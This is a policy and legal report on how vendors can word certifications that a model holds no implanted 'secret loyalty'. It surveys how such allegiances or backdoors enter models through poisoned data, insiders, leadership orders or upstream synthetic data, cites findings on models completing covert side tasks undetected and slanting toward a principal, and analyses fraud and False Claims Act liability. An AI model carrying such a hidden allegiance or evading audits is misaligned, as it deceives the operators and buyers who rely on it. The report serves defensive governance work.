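# What an AI vendor can truthfully certify about how its model was trained

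## What buyers want certified, and how an allegiance could get into a model

A large language model is a program that gets its behaviour from training. Its developer feeds it text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until it answers questions or writes code acceptably. Programmers can read ordinary source code line by line, but nobody can yet read a model's weights and list everything the model will do. A buyer who wants to know what is in a model therefore relies heavily on the vendor's account of how it was made. Government buyers increasingly want that account as a certification, a signed formal statement of fact or compliance.

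Buyers have reason to ask for certification. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, put the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts at $269 million in August 2022 and $4.3 billion a year later. They also cite an Ernst & Young figure that 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week.

A vendor may have to certify the model's data, behaviour or integrity. A statement about data covers what the model learned from, who supplied it and how the vendor filtered it. A statement about behaviour covers what the finished model does, for instance whether it has any hidden behaviour. A statement about integrity covers whether anyone has tampered with the model. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise what the system does.

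All three are complicated by the possibility of an implanted allegiance, a disposition that someone deliberately trains into a model to advance a particular party's interests without disclosure. Researchers call this a secret loyalty and call the party it serves the principal. The person who signs for the vendor may have no way of detecting one. Can the signer truthfully make any statement that rules out an allegiance they cannot detect?

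### From raw data to released weights

Work on a model starts with data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a fair example of what a large developer discloses today. It lists public web pages gathered by the company's own crawler, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that other models generated. It also mentions cleaning and filtering the data, including removing duplicates. Many people can affect the data at this stage: anyone who publishes on the open web, any supplier of a dataset, and any employee who can edit the data or the filters. A careful vendor can document this stage well by recording the web address and date of each page, naming the model that generated each synthetic sample, and logging every filter. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping all of these records, but their recommendation is little evidence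 of how many vendors do.

In pre-training, the long first run, the model learns to predict text across the whole collection. The engineers who run it can alter the code, the data or the weights themselves. They regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and log the model's error rate at each one, so crude tampering with the weights shows up as a sudden jump in error. Subtler changes are harder to detect. A hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, is the usual way to prove that a file is untouched, but the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed file to compare against. A full record might hold the weights before and after every step, along with the data, settings and random seeds, but Banerjee and Aarne expect that this would create major storage bottlenecks, and they call for research into a version that scales. An auditor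 also cannot check the weights by rerunning the training, because two runs of the same recipe do not normally produce identical weights.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, using smaller sets of example answers, human ratings and rewards for good performance. Anthropic engages workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model in tests. Most post-training data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne say an attacker generally needs inside access, though outsiders have a small opening through user feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. They also think it likely that companies vet this data less strictly than web data, because companies expect poisoned data from the internet and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. They offer no measurements to support this. The records that could remain are the datasets, the history of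 code changes, and a note of who approved what.

At release the vendor settles on a final version and copies the weights to its servers, or publishes them. The hash is most useful at this stage, because anyone with the reference value can check that the model in service is the one the vendor approved. This guards against an attacker who swaps in an altered copy. But the check won't detect an allegiance that was already in the approved copy, because the hashes will still match.

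The hash also covers only part of the product. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so a statement about the weights is not enough to establish what a given customer's system will do. Developers also keep training models after release, as the essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out, so a certificate that does not name a version may soon no longer describe the model in use.

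### What counts as an implanted allegiance

The fullest attempt at a definition is the research agenda of May 2026. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes a model whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without this being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary from Forethought, a research group that works on the subject, adds the condition that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. Under that condition, a vendor certifying that its model has no such allegiance denies only that someone intentionally caused one, which is a much smaller claim than denying that the model covertly favours anyone for any reason. In this report, "implanted allegiance" includes the condition of intent.

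The agenda sorts allegiances along two dimensions. The first is activation breadth, which ranges from an allegiance that activates only on a trigger the attacker chose to one that has the model assess every situation for a chance to help the principal. The second is the breadth of the action space, which ranges from a single action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges useful at the time. A model that inserts one particular flaw into code when it sees one particular phrase is narrow on both dimensions. A model that advises thousands of officials and slants its advice in favour of a foreign ministry whenever it judges that safe is broad on both.

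The narrowest loyalties overlap with backdoors, which are behaviours fixed in advance that appear only when a particular trigger is in the input. Banerjee and Aarne's example is a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker, then fails to engage. According to Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the difference is that the attacker specifies the behaviour in a backdoor but only the goal in a loyalty. A model with a loyalty then has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection and pick an action. Many cases fall between the two. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) treats backdoors and loyalties as points on one spectrum, and a backdoor that serves an undisclosed principal can reasonably be called both.

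An open ideological slant is easier to detect than a hidden allegiance. If a model takes the Chinese Communist Party's side whenever a user raises Taiwan, that may be harmful, and it may be intentional, but an evaluator can find it by asking about Taiwan a few dozen times. Banerjee and Aarne rank this as the least worrying kind of subversion for that reason, though they concede that people will always disagree about what counts as neutral. A preference that the developer has written into its published specification is also open, and Kwon and colleagues leave such cases to governance, market pressure and public scrutiny.

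A model can also become misaligned in ways that nobody intended and that serve no one. In one experiment, researchers trained models on examples of insecure code, and the models then asserted that AIs should enslave humans.

A model can become loyal to someone without anyone intending it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay that distinguishes a hidden motive's origin from its content, describes a hypothetical case in which a badly designed reward accidentally makes a model loyal to the company's chief executive. The essay suggests that something similar may have happened when the chatbot Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering. A vendor with such a model could truthfully certify that no one implanted an allegiance, even though the model favours the chief executive.

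Anyone who deliberately plants an allegiance has to interfere with the normal training process. According to the same essay, this may leave traces for an investigator to look for in logs, data, saved weights or the history of code changes. Accidental misalignment arises from the training itself, so there is no tampering to trace.

### Are current models capable of it?

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which turns it to the attacker's purposes. They grade subversion from slant through backdoors up to the "sophisticated secret loyalty", a model that schemes for its principal across many situations without a trigger. They write that backdoors are already feasible, but that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for a sophisticated secret loyalty, which they expect to become feasible in the near future.

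*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a later essay, disputes part of this. It breaks the problem into three conditions: an attacker must be able to train the loyalty he wants into a model, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must be capable and well placed enough to do serious harm. The essay judges the first "already met or nearly so". It ties the third mainly to the automation of AI research, since a disloyal model that trains its successors could pass the loyalty on. It calls concealment the least certain of the three, partly because developers can read much of a model's written reasoning and can deny it private channels.

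Newer evidence on concealment comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection and at controlling what appears in its extended reasoning. The company considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These results measure ability, and Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no long-horizon strategic deception. The company also rates the model well below its human researchers at AI research.

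The claim that models lack the necessary abilities now looks too sweeping, at least for short covert tasks. It may still hold for sustained scheming on a principal's behalf. The loyalties that researchers have built and published are narrower. Lamerton and Roger trained small open models to be loyal to one politician, and the loyalty operates only under particular conditions. MATS, a research programme, describes follow-up work in *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which still presents catastrophic loyalties as a future possibility. But a vendor's statement that its model contains no implanted allegiance would be false even if the model contained only a narrow one.

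### Four sources, and who at the vendor would know

Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and company insiders as moderately likely. They consider terrorist groups moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed. They add misaligned AI systems as a fourth kind of attacker and largely discount ordinary criminals, who can make more money from theft and ransomware. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* allows for combinations, most obviously a state recruiting an employee. For a certificate, though, the attacker's identity matters less than how the allegiance gets into the model, because that determines whether anyone at the vendor knows about it.

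The vendor's own leadership may order the allegiance. Senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and pressure internal reviewers. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as precedents for power without accountability. The leaders who gave the order know about the allegiance, as do the staff who carried it out, if they understood it. An executive who signs the certificate may therefore be lying, while a contracts officer may sign it sincerely after asking the people with most reason to mislead him. Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity rules out modifications that are secret *or* unauthorized. A chief executive's order is arguably an authorization, so a certificate that ruled out only unauthorized modifications could be true of a model that the chief executive had turned to his own use.

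An insider may plant the allegiance without orders. Junior researchers work directly on training data and weights, and attract less attention than executives do. Only one person or a few would know about the allegiance, and the signer would not be one of them. But the signer could in principle find out, because access logs, code history and a rule that two people approve each change all make a lone insider's work harder to hide. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that one researcher would find a broad allegiance too difficult to plant without a lot of help from AI systems. If so, the researcher's requests to those systems would also be evidence. But nobody has yet documented such an attack, and the prediction offers little reassurance about narrow allegiances. An outsider who steals an engineer's credentials would leave much the same logs, but no employee would know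 about the allegiance.

If an outsider plants an allegiance through training data, there may be nobody at the vendor who knows about it. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later learned from, which let users get past its safety guardrails. That backdoor did not make the model loyal to a principal. They also calculate how effective a filter would have to be. Anthropic researchers found that 250 poisoned documents could backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. At about 1,150 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), that is roughly 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker must supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens a very large model might train on.

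The calculation extrapolates from small models to one several hundred times larger, and it concerns simple backdoors. Kwon thinks a general loyalty would probably need much more data, and Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether poisoned web text could instil a sophisticated one. The evidence that poisoning works is therefore good for backdoors but thin for broad allegiances. Where it does work, the signer knows nothing about it and is not to blame.

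Finally, a vendor can inherit an allegiance from an upstream model. For example, a company that takes another developer's published weights, trains them a little further and sells the result can account for all of its own work but may know nothing about the earlier training. An allegiance can also pass less visibly through synthetic data. Kwon describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a model instructed to love the United Kingdom wrote answers to everyday prompts. The researchers removed every overt reference to the country and trained a model from a different family on the remaining text, and that model also became pro-British. Kwon cautions that a fondness for Britain is far from a strategy for advancing British interests, but the trait did pass from one developer's model to another's through text that looked innocent.

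Someone at the upstream developer might know of an inherited allegiance, but nobody at the vendor would, and the vendor's logs would contain no sign of it. The upstream model can also be the vendor's own previous model, if it generated training data for the new one. In describing its training data, Anthropic says that other models generated some of it but doesn't name them.

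## When a signed statement is false, and when it is dishonest

Suppose a vendor's contracts officer signs a certificate stating "this model contains no hidden allegiance", where "hidden allegiance" means an implanted one. The vendor built the model on another company's weights, and an employee of that company had already planted an allegiance in them. The statement is false, but the officer has not lied, because she and everyone she asked believed it.

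The truth of the sentence depends only on the model, while the officer's honesty depends on whether she believes the sentence and has the basis for it that a reader would assume. In ordinary trade, truth, belief and basis usually go together. A dealer who says that a truck has a new engine has normally seen the engine or the invoice. A statement that a model has no hidden allegiances can be true even if the officer lacks that basis, or false even if she believes it, because nobody can yet inspect a model and confirm that it has none.

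The table gives the combinations for someone who signs this one sentence. She would have a basis for it only if an inspection method were reliable enough to justify a flat denial, and current tests may not be that reliable.

| Is the sentence true? | Does she believe it? | Does she have the basis it implies? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A true and honest statement: a reliable inspection cleared the model |
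| Yes | Yes | No | A lucky guess: she assumed the model was clean, and it was |
| Yes | No | Either | A failed lie: she thinks an insider planted an allegiance, but his attempt did not work |
| No | Yes | Yes | An honest mistake: a normally reliable inspection missed the allegiance |
| No | Yes | No | A sincere but unfounded falsehood: nobody examined the upstream model |
| No | No | Either | A lie: the executive who ordered the allegiance signs the certificate |

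An officer may sign without a basis and not realise it, for example because she wrongly thinks that her engineers ran a conclusive test. The law of fraud is much harder on an officer who knows that nobody ran such a test and that nobody could have.

### Representation, warranty and certification

A buyer's remedies for a false sentence depend partly on what kind of statement it is. A representation is a statement of past or present fact on which the other party may rely. The officer makes one when she gives the sentence to a prospective buyer. A buyer who then sues for fraud must prove something about the officer's state of mind as well as the falsehood, but the law has other remedies for careless misstatements and sometimes for innocent ones.

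A warranty is a contractual promise that a statement is true. A vendor that gives one is liable if the statement is false, regardless of what anyone at the vendor knew.

The word "certification" describes the form of a statement more than its legal effect. Any statement of fact in a certificate is a representation. If the parties write the certificate into the contract, that statement may also be a warranty. If the vendor relies on the certificate to get paid by the US government, the False Claims Act may also apply.

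Commercial Division Blog (2013) describes a ruling by Justice Ramos, a New York trial judge, on whether a buyer could sue for fraud over a false warranty. In New York, a party generally can't turn a breach of contract into a fraud case. But Ramos reasoned that a warranty concerns a present fact, so a seller who gives a false one has misrepresented that fact, not just made an insincere promise about the future. On that reasoning, a vendor that warrants that its model is clean when it knows otherwise could face claims for both fraud and breach of contract.

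### Promising a fact that nobody has checked

A person can honestly promise that a fact is true without knowing whether it is. Judge Learned Hand gave the standard explanation in *Metropolitan Coal Co. v. Howard* (1946). Thomas Howard had chartered his barge to a coal company under a contract that put the barge's capacity at 1,800 to 1,900 tons "or thereabouts". The company loaded 1,917 tons, which left the side of the barge only about eighteen inches above the water amidships. In December 1940, in seas no higher than usual for the season, waves broke in the hatch covers and the barge sank with the coal.

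Howard said he had thought the barge was fit for the voyage, but the court held him liable for the whole loss because the stated capacity was a warranty. It also refused to blame the coal company for overloading. According to Hand, the purpose of a warranty is to relieve the buyer "of any duty to ascertain the fact for himself". He added that the person giving it can't control the past, so the warranty amounts to a promise to pay if the fact turns out to be untrue. The same is true of a finished model. By the time the vendor signs, the model either has the allegiance or doesn't, and the vendor can only promise to bear the loss if it does.

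Howard's contract excused him from liability for defects that due diligence could not have discovered, if he had used due diligence to make the barge seaworthy. But Hand put the burden of proving diligence on Howard, partly because only the owner knows what he did to check. Howard offered little beyond his own belief. His records for the previous four years showed only one other cargo as large, and the barge had carried it in summer. A vendor who relied on a similar clause would probably need to show what it had done to look for an allegiance, since the vendor, like Howard, holds the records.

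New York's highest court later considered a buyer who had stopped believing the warranty, in *CBS v. Ziff-Davis Publ. Co* (1990, Judge Hancock for the majority). CBS had agreed to pay $362.5 million for twelve consumer magazines. Ziff-Davis, the seller, had warranted that its financial report on them followed accepted accounting principles. Before the sale closed, CBS investigated and came to believe that the report did not. Ziff-Davis replied that the complaint had no merit and threatened legal action if CBS backed out. They closed the sale, agreeing that neither side gave up any rights, and CBS sued.

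The lower courts dismissed the warranty claim because CBS had not believed the figures. Hancock reinstated it, reasoning that CBS only had to believe it was buying Ziff-Davis's promise that the figures were true, and that it had paid for that promise even if it later doubted them. Judge Bellacosa dissented. He thought the majority had discarded ninety years of precedent to rescue a company that could have refused to close. Not all other states follow New York, so the law firm Blank Rome, in *In Some Deals, Choice of Law Could Matter a Lot*, advises companies to consider this when choosing the governing law. Federal contract law would normally govern a sale to a federal agency, so *Ziff-Davis* is a guide there but not binding.

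Together the two decisions suggest that a vendor can honestly warrant a model it cannot fully inspect. Both parties may accept that nobody knows whether the model has an allegiance and agree that the vendor will bear the loss if it does. The vendor is honest as long as it doesn't pretend to know. The buyer gets a right to compensation but learns almost nothing about the model, except that the vendor was willing to take the risk.

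The compensation may also be hard to collect. Hand noted that a customer in the coal company's position has to prove the breach, and a barge that founders in ordinary seas is proof enough. An allegiance that works as its designer intended causes no such obvious failure. If nobody finds it, the vendor never pays, so the warranty is worth least against the best-hidden allegiances.

### Fraud for want of a basis

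A buyer who alleges fraud has to prove more than one who alleges breach of warranty, but need not prove that the signer knew the model had an allegiance. The Restatement (Second) of Torts is an influential summary of American tort law published by the American Law Institute. Under section 526, a misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker knows or believes that the matter is not as he represents it, lacks the confidence in its accuracy that he states or implies, or knows that he lacks the basis that he states or implies. So an officer who sincerely believes that her model is clean can still commit fraud if it is not, provided she wrote as though someone had established that it was clean when she knew that nobody had.

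The reasoning behind this appears in Nielsen v. Adams, a 1986 Nebraska decision reprinted in full in *Misrepresentation*, Open Casebook's collection of teaching cases. A man buying a house asked the owner whether she had had water problems elsewhere in the basement. She answered, "Absolutely not." He later took off the panelling and found that years of damp had rotted the wood behind it. The owner admitted concealing earlier leaks, so her case was about what she knew, not whether she had a basis for her answer. But the court also restated the whole law of fraud, quoting at length from a treatise by Prosser and Keeton.

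According to that treatise, someone who asserts a fact as if he knows it, while aware that he does not, means to deceive his listener about "the extent of his information", though he may not intend to deceive anyone about the fact itself. Good motives don't excuse him. This closely describes an officer who writes "this model contains no hidden allegiance" after her engineers have told her in writing that no available test could establish it.

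An unreasonable belief is not enough by itself to make a false statement dishonest. The treatise's example is Derry v. Peek, an 1889 English case in which the directors of a tramway company told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. It did not, and the directors had no good reason to think it did. But the House of Lords charitably accepted that they honestly believed it, and held that this was not deceit. An officer who naively supposes that routine quality tests would expose any allegiance is in much the same position. If a belief is foolish enough, a court may still infer that nobody really held it. The Nebraska court seems to have gone somewhat further than the Lords, since it would allow recovery where a reasonable person in the speaker's position could not honestly have believed the statement.

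### What "we believe" implies

A cautious officer might instead write, "We believe that this model contains no hidden allegiance." Justice Elena Kagan considered such wording in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company serving nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare's shares argued that the statement was false, but did not claim that the company had been insincere.

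Kagan illustrated the difference between fact and opinion with a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor brought out a sharper one last month, the statement is false, even if she hasn't heard about it. If she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, and does believe it, her statement is still true. Likewise, "this model contains no hidden allegiance" is false whenever there is one, and "we believe this model contains no hidden allegiance" is false only if the vendor does not believe it.

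But the Court also held that a sincere opinion can mislead, because a reasonable investor may take it to imply something about how the speaker reached it. Kagan's example is a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or despite its lawyers' contrary advice. The investor expects such a statement to rest on some meaningful inquiry and to fit reasonably well with what the company knows. The speaker need not disclose every fact that points the other way. The surrounding text also matters, since a reader has no reason to assume an inquiry took place if the document plainly says that none did.

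*Omnicare* interprets section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes companies liable, even without proof of intent to deceive, for misleading omissions in the documents they file before selling shares to the public. It applies to procurement certificates only by analogy, but the analogy is reasonable because Kagan drew on general works on torts and contracts as well as on the statute. A vendor that believed its model was clean but had never checked would resemble the company in her example that did not consult a lawyer. If its own audit team had reported suspicious behaviour, the vendor would resemble the company that ignored its lawyers.

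It is harder to say how much investigation a buyer is entitled to expect. Investors know roughly what a legal review involves, but there is no settled practice for finding implanted allegiances. A vendor and an agency could therefore honestly have quite different ideas of how much inquiry the same opinion implies.

### The False Claims Act

Vendors that sell to the US government are subject to the False Claims Act, which makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment liable. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court maintains focus on defendant's subjective beliefs in False Claims Act* (2023), the Justice Department has used the Act to recover more than $70 billion since 1986, largely in health care and defence contracting. Private people can also sue in the government's name, so an engineer who knows that the vendor never ran the tests its certificate implies it ran could start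 a case.

Under the False Claims Act, the government must prove both that the claim was false and that the vendor knew it, along with other elements such as the falsehood's importance to payment. An innocent vendor with a compromised model may breach a warranty, but it does not violate the Act. Under 31 U.S.C. 3729(b), "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

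An executive who ordered that a model be trained to hold an allegiance, and then signs a certificate saying it has none, has actual knowledge that the certificate is false. Deliberate ignorance would cover an executive who hears that the model keeps favouring one foreign supplier, sees a substantial risk that someone planted the preference, and tells the team not to investigate until the certificate has gone out. If he doesn't stop the team from investigating, but signs while aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the certificate is false, he acts with reckless disregard.

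These descriptions follow the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). Two pharmacy companies, SuperValu and Safeway, had to report their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes. Whistleblowers presented evidence that both companies sold many drugs mostly at a discount but reported the full price. Safeway, for example, charged $10 for 94% of its cash sales of one cholesterol drug over several years, while apparently reporting prices as high as $108. The companies replied that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it to mean the full price.

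The lower court had accepted that defence without asking what the companies themselves believed. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. Justice Thomas wrote that the Act concerns what the defendant thought when it submitted the claim, not how someone else might reasonably have interpreted the rules. He compared the companies to a driver who sees a sign saying "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". If a police officer has already told him that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable, the driver can hardly argue later that someone else might have thought 80 was acceptable.

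The wording of AI certificates is at least as ambiguous. A chief executive might order his engineers to make a model favour his other businesses, certify that it has no hidden allegiance, and later argue that his order did not create an "allegiance", or that it was not "hidden" because the engineers knew about it. Under *SuperValu*, that argument is unlikely to succeed if, when he signed, he understood the words to cover what he had done. Having someone who knew less sign the certificate might not protect the company either, because the defendants in *SuperValu* were companies, and much of the evidence of what they believed came from their executives' emails.

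Literal truth is not a complete defence either. In Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar (2016), a Massachusetts mental health clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, for specific kinds of counselling without disclosing that many of the staff providing it lacked the required qualifications and licences. The Supreme Court held that a claim can be a misleading half-truth when it makes specific representations about a service but omits the provider's failure to meet an important requirement. The Court did not decide whether every request for payment implies that the sender has complied with all the rules.

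A vendor could easily tell a half-truth about hidden allegiances. Suppose the contract required an inspection of the weights, but the vendor only asked the model a few hundred questions. The statement "We tested this model for hidden allegiances and found none" may be literally true, but under the reasoning in *Escobar*, omitting that the vendor never inspected the weights could make it misleading. The law is less certain for a vendor that sends an invoice and makes no specific statement about the model, because the Court left that question open.

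### The signer who guesses right

Suppose the officer flatly asserts that "this model contains no hidden allegiance". She knows that no test could show it, but she happens to be right.

A signer who had no grounds for her statement has broken no warranty if what the vendor promised is true. But she has still been dishonest if she let the buyer think she had grounds. It is harder to say whether anyone can hold her liable for that dishonesty.

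In tort, the buyer must first identify a false representation. Section 526 applies only to misrepresentations, explaining when they are fraudulent, and the Nebraska court listed falsity as a separate element of the claim. Because the officer's sentence about the model is true, the buyer would have to argue that she also implied she had a basis for it, and that this implied statement was false. Prosser and Keeton's remark about deceiving someone over the extent of one's information supports that argument, although they were explaining intent and did not propose dropping the falsity requirement.

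The two Supreme Court cases offer some further support. In *Omnicare* the Court accepted that an opinion can imply facts about the inquiry behind it, and it would be strange if a confident assertion implied less than a hesitant one. In *SuperValu* it gave the example of a plumber who tells a homeowner that his work complied with state law. His statement is about the law, but it also implies facts about the pipes. This example gives the buyer only limited help, because the implied facts concern the work and not how carefully the plumber checked it.

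The vendor also has an argument from *Omnicare*. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a chief executive who says her televisions are the sharpest on the market without believing it, when in fact they are. The Court said that section 11 would not make her liable, because an accidentally correct statement is unlikely to harm anyone and liability for bad motives alone could encourage vexatious lawsuits. The executive misstates only her own belief, whereas the officer misleads the buyer about whether anybody has checked, and the buyer may skip its own precautions as a result. But a plaintiff in tort must also show damage, and the buyer of a clean model would struggle to show much unless it could prove that it paid extra for an assurance that had no basis. The tort claim would probably fail on that point even if the court accepted the unspoken statement.

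The False Claims Act might lead to a different result. It also requires falsity, and a guilty state of mind does not make a true claim false. But if a court treated the certificate as a half-truth about the vendor's inquiry, the government would not face the same difficulty over damage, since it can generally recover civil penalties without proving a loss. *Escobar* makes that argument possible but does not settle it, because the clinic in that case had left out its failure to meet requirements for the service, while our officer has left out only the weakness of her evidence. The government's case would be stronger if the contract required the vendor to have evidence before certifying.

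Conversely, when the officer guesses wrong, she may also be liable for fraud in tort but not under the Act. Suppose the model does contain an allegiance, and she knew she had no adequate basis for denying it but sincerely thought the chance of one was tiny. Under section 526, it is enough for fraud that she knew she lacked the basis she implied. The Act's definition of "knowingly" concerns the truth or falsity of the information, and in *SuperValu* the U.S. Supreme Court described recklessness as awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false. An officer who honestly put the risk at one in ten thousand might not have that awareness. The government could reply that she knew her implied claim to have a basis was false, but that again depends on whether a court finds that the certificate implies one.

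A looser test of recklessness would also help the government. In some areas of civil law, a person is reckless if the risk was so obvious that he should have known about it, whether or not he did. The Court expressly left open whether that test ever applies under the Act. If it did, a court would give less weight to the officer's private estimate of the odds and more to published research on implanted allegiances.

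In all of these cases, a court applying *SuperValu* would look at what the officer believed when she submitted the claim, and at that point she cannot tell whether her guess is right. She could avoid most of the difficulty by telling the buyer what the vendor had checked and what it could not check, but then she would not be signing the unqualified denial the buyer asked for.

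## Absolute, knowledge-qualified and intent-qualified wording

A lawyer advising the contracts officer would probably tell her to narrow her sentence. "This model contains no hidden allegiance" is absolute wording because it asserts a fact without limiting it by knowledge, intent or effort. She could add a qualifier and assert only what certain people know, what the vendor meant to do, or how hard it tried. Each qualifier changes what would make the sentence false. Qualifiers generally make a sentence safer to sign and less useful to the buyer, though by very different amounts.

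### What each qualifier changes

Without a qualifier, the sentence is false if the model has an allegiance, no matter who put it there or whether anyone at the vendor could have found it.

"To the vendor's actual knowledge, this model contains no hidden allegiance" is false only if there is an allegiance and the relevant people know about it. An officer who strongly suspects, without proof, that an engineer has tampered with the model could truthfully sign that sentence, but not "we believe that this model contains no hidden allegiance", because she doesn't believe it. The reference to knowledge sounds more precise but tells the buyer less, and it may not protect the officer. A court could treat her silence about the suspicion as a half-truth, and under the False Claims Act deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge.

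A buyer can ask for knowledge after reasonable inquiry, which can be worded in two ways. The officer can state what named people know "after reasonable inquiry". This implies that an inquiry took place, so it is misleading if none did, even if the model is clean. Or she can state what those people know *or would know* if they had made a reasonable inquiry. That statement is false if such an inquiry would have found the allegiance, even if nobody made one. The second wording is better for the buyer because the vendor gains nothing by not looking.

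Both versions depend on what counts as a reasonable inquiry, a phrase already used in a statement that federal contractors sign. US law bars agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by Huawei, ZTE and several other Chinese companies, and from contracting with firms that rely on it. Bidders must therefore state, after a reasonable inquiry, whether they use such equipment. A clause long numbered 52.204-25 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rules, defines a reasonable inquiry as one designed to uncover any information in the company's possession about who produced or provided the equipment. The definition expressly excludes any need for an internal or third-party audit.

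This works tolerably well for routers, because the maker's name is usually on the box or the invoice. It would also work for a statement about which upstream models a vendor had used. But no label or invoice would show a model's allegiance. Suppose the vendor's access logs show an engineer changing training data late one night. Somebody would have to go through the logs systematically to notice, and that sounds a lot like an internal audit. A certificate that borrowed the telecommunications definition could therefore be true of a model that an insider had tampered with, even though the evidence was in the vendor's own files.

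An intent qualifier changes little by itself. An implanted allegiance is by definition one that somebody caused deliberately, so "nobody has intentionally trained a hidden allegiance into this model" is false in exactly the same cases as the absolute sentence. The vendor is protected by naming whose intent counts. "The vendor has not intentionally trained a hidden allegiance into this model" does not cover deliberate acts by poisoners or upstream developers. But it is still an absolute statement about the vendor, so it is false if the chief executive ordered the training, even if the officer who signs it never knew about the order.

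It is less clear whether that sentence covers a rogue employee. Courts generally attribute an employee's acts to the company when he does his job for the company's benefit, but are more reluctant when he works against it for somebody else. A researcher who plants an allegiance for a foreign intelligence service is working against his employer, so the vendor could argue that it intended nothing itself. The buyer can avoid this argument by writing "neither the vendor nor any of its employees or contractors".

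"The vendor used commercially reasonable efforts to keep hidden allegiances out of this model" is a process statement. It describes what the vendor did in building the model, so its truth doesn't depend on whether the model has an allegiance. It is false if the vendor did less than a reasonable business would have done in its position, and the word "commercially" gives the vendor grounds to take cost into account. The standard is vague in any industry, but especially in this one, which has no settled practice for finding allegiances. A vendor can argue that doing very little is reasonable if most developers do the same.

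### Whose knowledge counts

A company knows things only through its people, so a knowledge qualifier needs to list the people whose knowledge counts. If the certificate lists only the contracts officer and a deputy general counsel, neither of whom is involved in training, the certified statement would be true of almost any model, including one that the chief executive had ordered engineers to corrupt. A buyer who reads only that statement would probably not realise this, because the list is usually in the definitions.

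If the contract doesn't list the people whose knowledge counts, "to the vendor's knowledge" could mean the knowledge of the board, of senior managers or of any employee, and the parties may not find out which until a court decides.

A useful list would include the people most likely to know about each source of an allegiance: the chief executive and anyone else who can override security controls, the heads of pre-training and post-training, the head of security, and whoever chose the datasets and upstream models. The officer would then have to ask each of them before signing.

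Even a good list will usually miss an insider, who may be a junior researcher. If the vendor extended the list to every employee, the officer would be vouching for what thousands of people know, and the insider would not answer her honestly. Evidence of an allegiance can also be scattered. One engineer may know that someone replaced a checkpoint without explanation, and another may know that the model keeps recommending the same supplier. Neither knows of an allegiance, so a statement limited to the listed people's actual knowledge is true even if both engineers are on the list. An inquiry that brought the two facts together might uncover the allegiance, so a buyer should usually care more about the inquiry than about adding names.

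Leaving a guilty executive off the list of people whose knowledge counts can make a certification literally true, even if the people who drafted it were dishonest. The vendor may still be liable, because under *SuperValu* the executive's emails could help show what the company believed.

### "No hidden allegiance" in five wordings

Suppose a vendor sells a federal agency a model that has an implanted allegiance. The certificate names the chief executive, the head of training and the head of security. It also describes an inquiry in which the vendor questions everyone who could change the data or the weights, reviews the access logs and code history, and asks any upstream developer how it trained its model. In cases where the leadership is the source of the allegiance, the chief executive gave the order.

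| Wording | Ordered by leadership | Planted by an insider | Planted by an outsider through data | Inherited from an upstream model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This model contains no hidden allegiance." | False | False | False | False |
| "To the actual knowledge of the three named people, this model contains no hidden allegiance." | False | True, unless the insider is one of the three or they have found out | True, unless they have found out | True, unless they have found out |
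| "The three named people do not know of any hidden allegiance in this model, and would not know of one after the stated inquiry." | False | False if the questions, logs or code history would have exposed it | Probably true | True, unless the upstream developer's answers would have exposed it |
| "The vendor has not intentionally trained a hidden allegiance into this model." | False | Open to argument | True | True |
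| "The vendor used commercially reasonable efforts to keep hidden allegiances out of this model." | Almost certainly false | True if its internal controls were reasonable | True if its data filtering was reasonable | True if it checked the upstream model reasonably |

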